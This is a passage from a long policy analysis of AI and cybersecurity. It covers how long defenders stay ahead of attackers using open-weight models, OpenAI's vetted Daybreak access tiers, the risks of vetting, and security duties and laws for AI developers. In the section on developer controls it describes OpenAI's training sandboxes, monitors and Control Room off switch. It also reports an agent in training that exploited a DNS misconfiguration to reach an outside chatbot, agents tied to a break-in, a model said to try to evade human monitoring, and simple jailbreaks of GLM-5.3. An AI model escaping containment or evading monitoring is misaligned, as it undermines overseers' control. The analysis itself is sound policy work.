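| Raschka | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro (November) | 64 days |
| Raschka | General ability | Amazon Ergo (December) | 175 days |

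Attackers can download whichever open-weight model is best, so Amazon's longer lag gives defenders little reassurance. AISI and Epoch both made their cyber comparisons before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were released, so defenders' lead may already be shorter than four to five months.

Vetted defenders probably have a longer lead than the general public. Raschka counts only from publicly available models, and he notes that the labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. On 5 November, the day after Kimi's weights came out, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of approved customers in Daybreak Red, the sensitive tier of its cyber defense program. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's figures, the model built working exploits for 948 Linux vulnerabilities, against 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol in the same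 setup. Those customers are well ahead of anyone using Kimi. A hospital outside the program has only the same lead as every other paying customer, including any attacker who can get and keep an account.

### What Moonshot's filtering achieved

The makers of open-weight models could lengthen defenders' lead by releasing models that are worse at hacking. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing material about cyberattacks from the model's training, The Next Web reported in October (*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still above its predecessor's 33%.

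Moonshot's filtering doubled the model's failure rate on the test, to 19% compared with 9.5% without it. But it removed only about a sixth of the gain over the previous version, since the score rose by 48 points instead of 57.5. The gain matters more to a thief deciding whether to switch to the new model, which still scores about two and a half times as high as the old one.

This is probably because hacking overlaps so much with ordinary programming. A model that can read the hospital's code, notice the missing check and test a repair already has most of the skills it needs to write the exploit. Moonshot could presumably have removed more, but at some point that would have made the model worse at the work its customers want.

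Filtering training data still has the advantage of being harder to reverse than the usual safeguards. AISI notes that users of an open-weight model can often undo its training to refuse harmful requests. To add knowledge that was filtered out, they would have to train the model on it, which takes data, skill and computing power, though a well-funded group could manage it.

Z.ai went the other way. It had GLM-5.3 practice cyber tasks in controlled environments to make it better at finding vulnerabilities, as Axios reported, and then delayed the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes these as temporary guardrails, in contrast to the permanent registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their strongest cyber models. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards with simple techniques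 between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's own models. (Anthropic competes with Z.ai.)

Moonshot's restraint by itself gives defenders very little extra time, because the length of their lead depends on the least careful company with a strong open-weight model. A US legal duty would be hard to enforce against a Chinese developer whose model is already on a thief's computer.

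### The lead and the repair

A rough calculation shows why the difference between two months and five matters. The figures below are invented and cover one flaw in the hospital's software, starting on the day a frontier model that can find it is released.

| Step | Days without AI | Days with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Get money and staff for a security review | 30 | 30 |
| Find the flaw and confirm that it is real | 30 | 3 |
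| Write and test the patch | 30 | 5 |
| Get approval, find a quiet period and install it | 45 | 45 |
| Total | 135 | 83 |

With a lead of five months (about 150 days), the hospital finishes with only 15 days to spare without AI. If the lead is 64 days, as with Kimi, it finishes 19 days late even with AI. AI has already cut the technical work from 60 days to eight, so a better model could save at most eight more. To finish within 64 days, the hospital would have to cut the time for its budget meeting and installation from 75 days to 56, which would require more cooperation from its finance department.

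A real hospital has many security flaws and fixes them gradually. Suppose it starts with 200 and fixes half of the remaining flaws every 60 days. It would have about 95 left after 64 days and about 35 after 150 days. By this measure, even a short lead is worth having, although an attacker may need only one flaw.

Both calculations assume that attackers have to find the flaw themselves, but a published patch can show them where it is. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested this on the Firefox browser in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*. They gave GLM-5.3 the fixes that Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, had published but not yet shipped to users. The model produced a working attack on each of six recent releases in under two days, less than the week between Mozilla's updates, for about $1,000 of computing per release.

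The result has limits. The team spent more than $100,000 on building its test environment and early experiments. The attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since fixed, and similar attacks on Google's Chrome failed. Ament and colleagues make no claim about the overall balance between attackers and defenders. But if the same approach works on other software, the hospital's last 45 days are the most dangerous part of the repair. The hospital might have a lead of months while only the frontier model can find the flaw, but two days once the patch is public.

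OpenAI's experience also suggests that installing fixes is a separate problem. *The defender's window is closing*, the company's page about its Defense Factory, describes a security sprint that involved more than 250 people and took priority over everything except critical business operations. Participants closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. But later checks showed that some patches engineers had accepted into the code had not reached all of OpenAI's machines. Few organizations could assign 250 people to such a job, and OpenAI also has some of the best models in the world to help it.

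### Why a better model does not speed up every repair

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has an explanation for the slow rows in the table. *One does not simply defend agentically*, by NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, Dave Chismon, starts from security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that the attacker's problems are all technical and the defender's are all political. An attacker asks whether an exploit exists for a vulnerability, or how to avoid detection, and an agent can try an answer, see whether it worked and try again.

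Defenders need other people's agreement to make changes. *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers* (Heaton, 2026) lists the NCSC's examples: getting money to replace an old server, agreeing on a time for patching, and winning approval for a firewall change when nobody knows what it might break. Security is one cost among many for the organization, while breaking in is the attacker's whole job. Mistakes also have worse consequences for defenders. If an attacker's agent crashes a hospital's appointment system, the attacker moves on to another target, but if the hospital's own agent crashes it, patients miss their appointments and someone has to take responsibility.

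In his post, Brockman says he asked ChatGPT to check his personal website, and it found 13 issues in about 15 minutes. It then spent an hour fixing them, which included changing his security settings, removing an insecure piece of software and moving the site to another hosting service. It could work that fast because Brockman owns the site and needed no one's permission to change it. A hospital's records system would be slower to fix, because patients' treatment depends on it and changes usually need approval.

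Flake's maxim is too simple, since searching millions of lines of code for a missing check is a hard technical problem. Chismon thinks defenders can do a lot to make agents useful. But his argument weakens OpenAI's two reasons for expecting defenders to be ahead, direct access to their own code and better models, because both speed up the technical work. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports Chismon's conclusion that AI-enabled attacks will probably grow while automated defenses struggle to keep pace.

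SecureWorld's *Alert* quotes Gallagher, who works on the security of connected devices, as saying that cheap open-weight attack tools will hit industrial control systems and connected devices hardest. He includes security cameras, door access panels, and building heating and ventilation systems. Owners often don't know what devices they have and seldom patch them. If a water utility starts with 200 flaws and takes two years to remove half of them, about 188 remain after 64 days and 173 after 150, so it hardly matters to the utility which measurement of the gap is right.

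This objection is correct about repair, but defenders can also limit access to flawed systems. For example, a technician can take a pump controller off the public internet in an afternoon, which leaves the flaw in place but makes it much harder to reach. A lead of a few months is long enough for this kind of work if the utility knows that the controller exists. Agents may help most with finding such equipment. OpenAI began its own sprint by mapping its systems, and agents helped build the inventory.

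### The case for giving everyone the better models

Joshua Saxe, a security researcher, thinks AI can favor defenders, but only if far more of them get it. *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (Saxe, 2026) argues that defenders greatly outnumber attackers, have far more computing power, and control the software under attack, so they can check it before release. Defenders also have more to gain from AI, he writes, because skilled attackers can already get into any organization they like by traditional means. He says defenders are losing, which gives them a strong reason to adopt AI quickly.

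In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe's best argument is that criminals who use a closed model leave a record of their methods and targets with the company that runs it. That risk held attackers back, but GLM-5.2 removed it, because a group can run the model on eight high-end chips in a warehouse and retrain it to accept any request. Attackers with something to hide will prefer such a model even if it is somewhat worse. Restrictions on closed models then fall mainly on defenders, as Hugging Face found when commercial models refused to help with its investigation.

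Saxe wants companies to make frontier cyber abilities widely available in closed models, while monitoring for abuse and responding quickly. He also wants stronger American open-weight models, because he thinks it is more dangerous for the world's servers to depend on models under Chinese influence than for attackers to gain another tool. He and OpenAI both want defenders to have wide access to closed models, but they disagree about how organizations should get it. If defenders' lead over attackers lasts four months and most hospitals spend those months waiting for approval, the lead will protect only the organizations that were approved early.

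The weakest part of Saxe's case is his claim that defenders will adopt AI quickly because they are losing. He says attackers get into most networks through administration pages open to the internet, logins without a second check, old software with known flaws, and accounts with too many privileges. Organizations were already losing years ago and could have fixed most of these problems then without AI. His point about skilled attackers also leaves out unskilled ones, who have the most to gain from a capable agent. Saxe himself expects criminals to start selling access to open-weight hacking models, much as they now sell malware and stolen passwords.

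Still, the NCSC's argument doesn't refute him. Slow approvals are a reason to give more organizations early access, since the hospital that takes longest to install a patch most needs to know about the flaw on the first day. But with approvals that slow, access alone may not help that hospital much.

### What attackers do with AI so far

Writing in July, Saxe saw no crisis. Attackers were using AI for reconnaissance, phishing, translation and coding help, and he read threat reports from the large AI companies and the NCSC as evidence that AI mostly improved tactics they already had.

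There were exceptions even then. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) cites a large espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in the fall of 2025, in which AI did almost all the work. It adds that by mid-August 2026 suspected Chinese actors had reportedly used autonomous tools against several government organizations in an Asian country. Booz Allen sells cyber defense and gives the August case only one sentence. Still, the two cases suggest that the most capable attackers did not wait for open-weight models to catch up.

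The expected surge in attacks had not come by September. Martin reported that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. He also reported that models from four companies had reached real systems during security tests over the summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. This complicates the idea of a lead, because an attacker with a leaked password doesn't need the newest model, and a four-month lead doesn't protect the hospital from a method that already works.

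Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, had argued in early October that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview had leaked in April. GLM-5.3 had similar skills, its weights had been public for over a month, and little seemed to have changed. A run of disclosures of critical vulnerabilities in widely used software followed, along with more reports of hacks, in what people in the field called "Black October". By the end of the month Lambert largely stood by his view but was "nervous about it". He fairly pointed out that finding an exploit is only one step in an attack. A thief using the Firefox exploit, for example, would also have to get people to visit a malicious page.

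The NCSC has since become more insistent. It published advice on attacks created with "agentic offensive frameworks" in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, and warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that progress in frontier models changes the risk calculation for every organization.

The quiet months after GLM-5.3's release are not enough to show whether the defender's window is real. Defenders may have used their head start well, attackers may have been slow to learn new tools, or some break-ins may not be known yet. The first explanation would mean that OpenAI's plan is working, but under the other two, hospitals have had extra time that they cannot count on having again.

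## Giving vetted defenders access to stronger models

The obvious way to use a lead over attackers is to give defenders better models while the lead lasts. OpenAI's October blueprint asks AI companies and governments to do this before offensive skills become widely available. The blueprint's opening pages don't specify who counts as a defender, which models a defender should get, or what a company owes an applicant it turns down. OpenAI has already settled most of these questions for its own existing program, which is the best guide to what the proposal would mean in practice.

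### How a defender gets in

Trusted Access for Cyber is OpenAI's vetting, and Daybreak is the set of models and products that approved users receive. (The program's web page, OpenAI's *Daybreak*, uses the name "Daybreak Access" for the vetted route.) The lowest tier is for individuals who want to secure their own code, and the highest is for organizations that protect many others. In its April plan, OpenAI based the level of access on four things:

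- Identity, meaning who the applicant is.
- Use case, meaning the work that needs a stronger model.
- Security posture, meaning how well the applicant protects its own systems. This matters because a careless user could lose the account to a thief.
- Defensive impact, meaning how much the work would protect other people.

As the models get more capable or permissive, users also have to sign legal statements, commit to a minimum level of security, report abuse and accept monitoring. TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders* compared this to holding a privileged, monitored account rather than subscribing to ordinary business software.

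On 11 August, OpenAI divided Daybreak into two tiers (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*).

| Access | Models | Intended work |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | Mainline models with the default safeguards | General use |
| Daybreak Blue | Mainline models, for verified defenders | Common defensive work |
| Daybreak Red | Specialized cyber models, for approved organizations | More sensitive and technically demanding work |

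The specialized models refuse fewer requests. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*, the Red tier's first model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, complies with a high proportion of requests for authorized vulnerability research. An earlier model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, had extra training for reverse engineering, or working out what a compiled program does without its source code.

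Approved users still face restrictions and monitoring. When OpenAI announced the original program in *Trusted Access for Cyber*, it continued to forbid them to steal data, create or spread malware, or run destructive or unauthorized tests. OpenAI runs automated checks while they use a model. It also reviews their activity afterwards and compares it with intelligence about known attackers, partly to find approved accounts that someone else has taken over. It can then move a user to a lower tier or end their access.

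A drawback of this monitoring for defenders is that a hospital that wants help from OpenAI's models has to send OpenAI its logs, which may contain patients' details and working passwords. Hugging Face avoided this in July by running an open-weight model on its own servers.

### A hospital's contractor applies

Suppose a three-person security firm looks after four small hospitals, one of which has the flawed test-results page. The firm wants to check the page, prove the flaw is real and get it fixed. It should be a natural applicant, because OpenAI planned in April to reach small hospitals through firms like this one.

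A three-person firm with four clients can easily establish its identity and purpose. It may have more trouble vouching for its own security, since three people can't watch their systems around the clock. The test of defensive impact also puts it at a disadvantage, because it looks unimportant next to a vendor with four thousand clients.

The contractor would probably need a subsidy as well. OpenAI's $1 billion support program, announced in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), gives priority to water and wastewater systems, grid operators, state and local governments, community and regional banks, nonprofits, open-source maintainers and others with limited security resources. The list doesn't name hospitals, though OpenAI mentions health systems later in the announcement. A county hospital could qualify as local government and a charitable one as a nonprofit. A small for-profit hospital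 would have to show that it runs critical infrastructure or can't afford enough security. The contractor might count as one of the "supporting organizations" that OpenAI also invites to inquire. Eligible groups can register their interest on the *Daybreak* page, but registering doesn't guarantee help.

If OpenAI approves the firm for Blue, an agent might read the page's code, find the missing check and draft a patch in an afternoon. That would help a firm that could never have hired a specialist for the job. But the agent needs the source code, and if the hospital bought the software, the vendor may not share it. The contractor would then have to reverse engineer the software, which OpenAI's specialized models are better at. If the vendor also runs the page on its own servers, the hospital can't authorize a test of them. OpenAI rightly forbids unauthorized testing, so the contractor has to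 ask the vendor for permission and wait. Once there is a patch, the hospital still has to approve it and find a quiet night to install it.

Suppose someone breaks into the hospital before the contractor has applied. If the contractor pastes a log full of attack commands into an ordinary account, the model may refuse to read it, as commercial models did when Hugging Face was investigating its intruder. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to the vetted program during that investigation, but Hugging Face is a well-known AI company and the intruder was OpenAI's own model. An unknown contractor can't count on the same treatment, and neither the April plan nor the September announcement commits OpenAI to a deadline for deciding on applications. It is therefore sensible to apply long before an incident, which is easier for firms that already follow security news closely.

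The contractor could instead buy a product from one of OpenAI's partners. In September OpenAI counted more than 35 partner products and services that use its cyber models. This route may spare the contractor some of the vetting, since the vendor has already dealt with OpenAI. But OpenAI describes these as enterprise products, and four small hospitals may not be able to afford enterprise prices.

OpenAI responds to the worry that small organizations will miss out by offering training and technical help along with access. It is also running a pilot with MS-ISAC, which supports state and local defenders, and holds regular meetings with utilities, local governments and community banks. The second meeting for utilities drew participants from 40 states and the District of Columbia, who together serve more than half of the US population. A group of utilities can only reach that share if some of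 them are very large, so the figure is little evidence of whether utilities with a single technician attended.

### What the usage figures measure

By 3 September, thousands of defenders at 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces were using Daybreak. One company may have several workspaces, so the number of organizations could be well below 2,000. OpenAI named cybersecurity companies, defense organizations and law enforcement among the users. These groups are the easiest to vet. The 2,000 figure leaves out refusals, so it doesn't show what share of applicants OpenAI accepted.

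The $1 billion is a hundred times the $10 million in credits that OpenAI offered with the original program. OpenAI aims for defenders to use it up within six months, by early March 2027. In some places the company describes it as subsidized access to Daybreak, and in others as access together with training, technical support and partnerships. The mix matters to the contractor, who may need time and expertise more than computing. If OpenAI counts the credits at list price, the program will cost it less than $1 billion, because running a model costs OpenAI less than it charges.

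The commitment would give 20,000 small organizations $50,000 each if it were divided evenly. That would pay for many code reviews, or for a few months of work by a security engineer who could act on the results. OpenAI has set a target for using the money but none for flaws fixed or attacks stopped. A hospital that scans the same code every night will use up its credits faster than one that scans it once and spends the next month fixing the flaws.

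NATO's figure is the largest and the hardest to interpret. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, published on 17 November, puts NATO's use at up to 300 billion "raw input and output tokens" a month. A token is a piece of text, on average slightly shorter than an English word. NATO's Communications and Information Agency gives the alliance's core institutions their access. "Up to" suggests a peak month, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI says NATO uses AI tools to help defend allied networks* (2026) noted that OpenAI did not specify the period.

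Agents use tokens quickly because they reread material as they work. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps to review a program and reads 200,000 tokens of code and notes at each step. The review would use 20 million tokens, so 300 billion tokens would cover 15,000 such reviews. A less efficient agent that took 200 steps would use twice as many tokens without finding anything more. The 300 billion figure shows that NATO is using the models heavily, but an increase could come from wasted tokens as well as from better protection.

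The agency's general manager, Dylan Browne, seems to take a similar view. Zorz (2026), in *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens*, quotes him as saying that wider use will teach the agency about token consumption and costs, so that it can compare competing products and make better purchases. This suggests the agency is still working out what the product is worth.

European agencies have produced better evidence. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, used OpenAI's models to find four vulnerabilities in software that EU institutions run, and all four now have fixes. ENISA and CERT-EU, the EU institutions' emergency response team, also examined 27 software projects using several companies' models. The software's maintainers assessed 88 possible issues and confirmed 95% of them. In Poland, the national response team CERT Polska used OpenAI's models to help find six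 vulnerabilities in the operating system of MikroTik's network equipment. MikroTik released fixes, and CERT Polska confirmed that they stopped the attacks it had seen.

The Polish case comes closest to showing that access prevented harm, because someone followed the work from the flaw to a fix that blocks a known attack. But these agencies employ some of Europe's best defenders. CERT Polska's researchers directed the models and checked the findings on real systems, so a hospital without such researchers shouldn't expect the same results. The review of 27 projects also used other companies' models, so its results can't be attributed to OpenAI's models alone.

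Even a direct count of attacks would be hard to interpret. OpenAI opened Daybreak to Ukraine in September to protect civilian infrastructure, and *'Ukraine is already on the front line'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the country's response team handled nearly 6,000 incidents in 2025. If the number falls in 2027, Daybreak may have helped, or Russia's hackers may have moved to other targets. Comparing hospitals or utilities that got access early with similar ones that got it later would be far more convincing, and OpenAI could arrange this fairly easily because the program is growing in stages.

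### Anthropic's narrower release

Anthropic was more selective in the spring of 2026. Under Project Glasswing, it let selected partners use Claude Mythos Preview for defensive work and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. TechInformed reported that Anthropic's security testers had found the model much better than earlier ones at finding and exploiting zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about. This was a reason for caution because zero-days have no patch, so a criminal with such a model could attack even fully updated systems.

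In its April plan, OpenAI argued against such short lists. It expected the public to gain most from better security across society, and comparatively little from help for "a handful of chosen users".

Both companies carefully chose who could use their most dangerous models, so they were closer than this argument suggests. OpenAI, also worried about misuse, first gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to a limited group of vetted vendors, organizations and researchers. In June it limited GPT-5.5-Cyber to a small group of "trusted defenders", according to Telecompaper's *OpenAI expands in cybersecurity market with Daybreak partner programme*. In November it did much the same with GPT-6 Cyber. The companies differed mainly over what to offer the thousands of less prominent defenders. By August, Anthropic had signed the open letter asking for more defenders to get AI with cyber skills.

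The better approach for the hospital depends on where its flaw is. If the flaw is in a web browser or an operating system, a large software company with early access can fix it once, and the hospital gets the fix in its next update without applying for anything. Glasswing suits that kind of software well. But no partner will examine a page that one hospital commissioned from a local developer, or notice that the hospital left a server open to the internet. For those problems, someone who works for the hospital needs a capable model.

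### Mistakes in vetting

A vetting program can admit criminals and turn away honest defenders, and reducing one mistake usually increases the other. In an invented example, 10,000 people apply and 100 of them are criminals.

| Vetting | Criminals admitted | Honest applicants turned away |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate: stops 95% of criminals and 10% of honest applicants | 5 | 990 |
| Strict: stops 99% of criminals and 30% of honest applicants | 1 | 2,970 |

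The strict version keeps out four more criminals but denies access to 1,980 honest defenders, or 495 for each criminal kept out. Whether that is worth it depends on what those four could do with the model that they couldn't do without it. If they would have gained only a mainline model with fewer refusals, the strict vetting was probably a mistake, because they could download an open-weight model of nearly the same ability. If they would have gained GPT-6 Cyber, which is far better at building exploits, turning away 1,980 defenders may be reasonable.

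So it makes sense to be lenient with Blue and strict with Red, and OpenAI's tiers roughly follow that logic. Saxe would be even more lenient at the lower end. If he is right that attackers mostly avoid closed models, few criminals would apply, and a strict check would mostly turn away honest people. His argument is less reassuring about spies, who have the money to set up a plausible security company and the patience to behave well until they need the model.

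The first decision matters less because OpenAI can later withdraw access from a criminal it admitted, who will leave traces it can find. But this doesn't help an honest contractor it rejected, and OpenAI won't discover that mistake unless it asks what happened to the people it refused. Letting applicants appeal to someone outside the company would help, as would publishing how many small organizations apply and how many get in.

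### Stolen accounts

Ondrejka (2026), in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*, argues for verified access for American defenders but concedes that an intruder could steal their credentials. He blames the present imbalance on rules that bind only defenders, who must go through authorization, procurement and audits while attackers use stolen accounts and leaked models. Ondrejka is chief technology officer of Onebrief, which builds AI planning software for military commands, and he acknowledges a commercial interest in the access rules.

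The risk of theft grows with the number of accounts. If each approved organization had a one in 1,000 chance of losing its account in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be about 5% for a program with 50 members and about 86% for one with 2,000. Real organizations differ in how well they guard their accounts, but a program of Daybreak's size should expect occasional thefts. This is one reason to prefer Anthropic's short list, at least for the strongest models.

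The intermediaries meant to help small hospitals are a particular worry. Firms like the contractor manage their clients' computers with remote monitoring tools, which attackers like because the tools work equally well for them. TechInformed cites a report by the security company Guardz in which abuse of such tools made up 26% of detections, the largest campaign against individual computers in its data. An attacker who took over the contractor's systems might get a permissive AI model and a way into four hospitals at once.

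OpenAI would look for stolen accounts by watching for unusual behavior, but a contractor normally works on different clients' systems from week to week and often handles attack code, so a thief's activity might not stand out. OpenAI lists "scope controls" among Daybreak's protections, and these could help if they tie an account to the systems its owner has permission to test. A stolen account would then be of little use against a hospital the contractor has no permission to test. The contractor would have to update the list of permitted systems whenever it took on a client, which seems a small burden for the added protection.

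Denying the contractor access would not remove the danger either. The contractor would probably run an open-weight model on its own machine, as Hugging Face did, and OpenAI would not be monitoring it. Ondrejka points out that a malicious insider would also want a self-hosted model with its safety features off.

Even when the right person holds the account, the model itself may pose a risk. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) reports that, on the day it announced the $1 billion, OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at the time, and said the model could at times try to evade human monitoring. On its *Daybreak* page, OpenAI expects people to review important changes and to check independently that fixes work. NATO can afford staff to do this, but a three-person firm may be tempted to let the agent work without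 these checks, particularly if it applied because it was short of staff.

### What OpenAI gains

OpenAI sells the tools it recommends to defenders. Telecompaper treated the June partner program as an expansion into the cybersecurity market, and The Straits Times noted in September that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. A billion dollars of credits introduces thousands of organizations to OpenAI's tools. When the credits run out, a hospital that has built its routines around those tools will have to pay, switch or go without. The program's announcement does not give a price for use after the first six months.

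Vetting gives OpenAI more influence. OpenAI invites security companies to build its cyber models into their products, but it also sells its own product, Codex Security, for investigating and fixing vulnerabilities. It therefore decides how much access to give companies that may compete with it. There is no evidence that OpenAI has abused this position, but a rejected vendor would have reason to wonder whether competition affected the decision.

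None of this makes the policy wrong. Companies often recommend policies that benefit both themselves and others, and more than 150 organizations supported the August letter's call to equip more defenders. Many of them sell AI or security products and share OpenAI's interest, but the signatories that OpenAI lists also include General Motors and U.S. Bank, which will mostly be buying such products.

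The commercial interest matters more for the details, such as whether defenders come to depend on one supplier, because they can lose access to a model through no fault of their own. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI To Extend Cyber Program to Government Agencies* reported that in March the Trump administration designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to give the US military unrestricted access to its models. In June, more than 30 people from industry and universities called on the administration to free an Anthropic model, partly because networks needed patching, according to Kelley (2026) in *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic’s AI model*. A hospital that had built its defenses on a single company's model could be caught in a similar dispute.

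ENISA and CERT-EU reduced this risk by using several companies' models in their review. Small organizations can't easily do that if each AI company has its own application, checks and credits. Governments could fund credits that a hospital can spend with any supplier, and ask suppliers to accept one another's vetting, decide on applications within a fixed time and allow appeals. OpenAI might lose some customers under these terms, but they would fit the blueprint's opening pages, which call for putting "advanced AI" into defenders' hands without specifying which company's.

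## Security duties for companies that build, host and use AI

In its October blueprint, OpenAI would let AI companies decide which defenders get their stronger models, but it wants governments to require frontier model developers, inference providers, deployers and users "to secure the systems they control". All four groups would have the same duty, whether they train frontier models or use a chatbot to book patients' appointments. The blueprint's opening pages don't specify an enforcement agency, a penalty or a deadline.

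The opening pages also don't divide the work on alignment, monitoring, security and incident response among the four groups. The division matters a great deal because a hospital can't align a model and the model's developer can't patch the hospital's server.

OpenAI's own practice is the best guide to what the duties might involve, and the company described it four weeks later in *Managing frontier AI risk*. OpenAI belongs to all four groups because it builds models, runs them on servers, offers them to the public through ChatGPT and has employees who use them.

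### What each group could do

A developer controls a model before anyone else can use it. OpenAI does not yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during development, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a detailed summary of the November paper by the Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞. It trains frontier models without an internet connection, behind three barriers: a sandbox that limits what the model can access, a virtual machine that separates the work from the underlying computer, and a network boundary around the whole cluster. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to break out so that it can find weaknesses first. It also monitors all its frontier models' output during research. If a model reaches the internet, the monitoring system alerts security staff and automatically stops the work.

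For emergencies, OpenAI built a system called the Control Room, which cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. It runs on the same servers as the model, so it works even if a researcher forgot to write a stop function into an experiment. Research needs strict controls partly because the models have not finished their safety training, and partly because it can involve too many agents for people to review every action. OpenAI gives the example of 10,000 agents it put to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematical question about how fluids move.

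These controls have already failed once, on a small scale. On 20 September an agent in training exploited a mistake in OpenAI's settings for DNS, the system that matches website names to addresses, and sent questions to a chatbot outside the company. Monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the run after about two and a half hours. It then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added blocks in two independent layers. The response was much faster than in July, when agents were active for 11 days before OpenAI connected them to the break-in at Hugging Face.

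Still, an agent can do a lot in two and a half hours. Since August, OpenAI's staff have had 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm in the most severe cases. Either they did not rate this alert among the most severe, or they missed the limit. The Control Room's 35 seconds are also counted only from when someone gives the order. Lawmakers who require developers to have an off switch should specify who must use it and how soon.

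An inference provider controls its servers, its customers' accounts and the copies of the models it runs. It may not be able to change how a model behaves, but it can watch for abuse and cut off the people responsible. OpenAI uses agents and human reviewers to look for customers who misuse its models for cyberattacks or biological weapons, or who try to copy a model by collecting its answers. The agents and reviewers can combine evidence from several accounts, unlike a filter that checks one request at a time.

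An independent host could do the same for the open-weight models it runs, but it would have to look at its customers' traffic. A hospital, for example, may have chosen that host because it promised not to. The blueprint's opening pages leave open whether securing a system includes monitoring its users. If it does, hosts have a much heavier duty than it first appears.

A deployer controls what an application can reach. The startup that sells hospitals an appointment assistant could let it read free slots in the calendar but not patients' test results, keep a log of its actions, and have someone ready to switch it off. OpenAI faces a similar choice when it first gives employees a new model for everyday work. The model can then reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, which OpenAI regards as a major change in risk. Beforehand, OpenAI tests whether the model tries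 to get around security restrictions, and replays records of past programming work to see how it behaves. The startup couldn't afford all these tests, but it could at least try a new model on last month's appointments before connecting it to a live calendar.

Users are the hardest group to define, and the opening pages don't define them. OpenAI generally requires employees who use its coding tool, Codex, to turn on Auto-Review, which checks potentially dangerous actions and sends them back to the employee. A hospital could similarly require a person to approve any change an agent makes to patient records. It could also require a second check at login and close the accounts of people who have left. Lawmakers would presumably exempt patients, but they would still have to decide whether the duties apply to very small practices, such as a family doctor with two computers.

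### Laws and bills on frontier models

Existing laws on frontier models mostly bind developers. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state and send it summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles the California law but has a shorter deadline for incident reports.

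The European Union's AI Act has covered general-purpose models since August 2025. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft, and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, explains how they can comply. The Act as adopted allowed the European Commission to fine these providers from August 2026. But Stanciuc (2026) noted in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that the requests OpenAI sent Congress on 9 September came close to a system Brussels had "just agreed to thin out".

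The main comparison in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, a July 2026 bill that will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before its term ends in early January 2027. Rep. Trahan's office explains in *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026) that developers would report critical safety incidents to an under secretary, and that large developers would also report catastrophic risks from their models, including from internal use. The bill's text, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Each violation could cost up to $1 million per day. The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed outside organization to assess them continuously.

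A newer American proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026), would have the government supervise developers most closely. Federal agencies would sort models into hazard levels, as they already do with nuclear facilities and dangerous germs, and publish the safeguards for each level within six months. Federal examiners would work inside the companies that build the most advanced models, with full access to the models and facilities. Companies that sell AI for high-risk military and intelligence work would have to disclose known risks and significant incidents, and could be liable for harm if they knowingly hid serious risks or recklessly ignored warnings.

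The framework has no named author, which makes it hard to judge its chances of becoming law. It is separate from the six principles that Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, put forward in October under a similar title, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026).

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Who it binds | Who enforces it |
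|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force | Frontier developers, mainly large ones | State attorney general |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers | State authorities |
| EU AI Act | In force for general-purpose models | Developers that offer such models in the EU | European Commission |
| FRONTIER Act | Pending in Congress | Frontier developers, with more duties for larger ones | US attorney general and participating states |
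| November framework | Proposal | Developers of the most advanced models; defense contractors | Federal examiners |
| OpenAI's October blueprint | Proposal | Developers, inference providers, deployers and users | Not named in the opening pages |

### Where OpenAI asks for more and where for less

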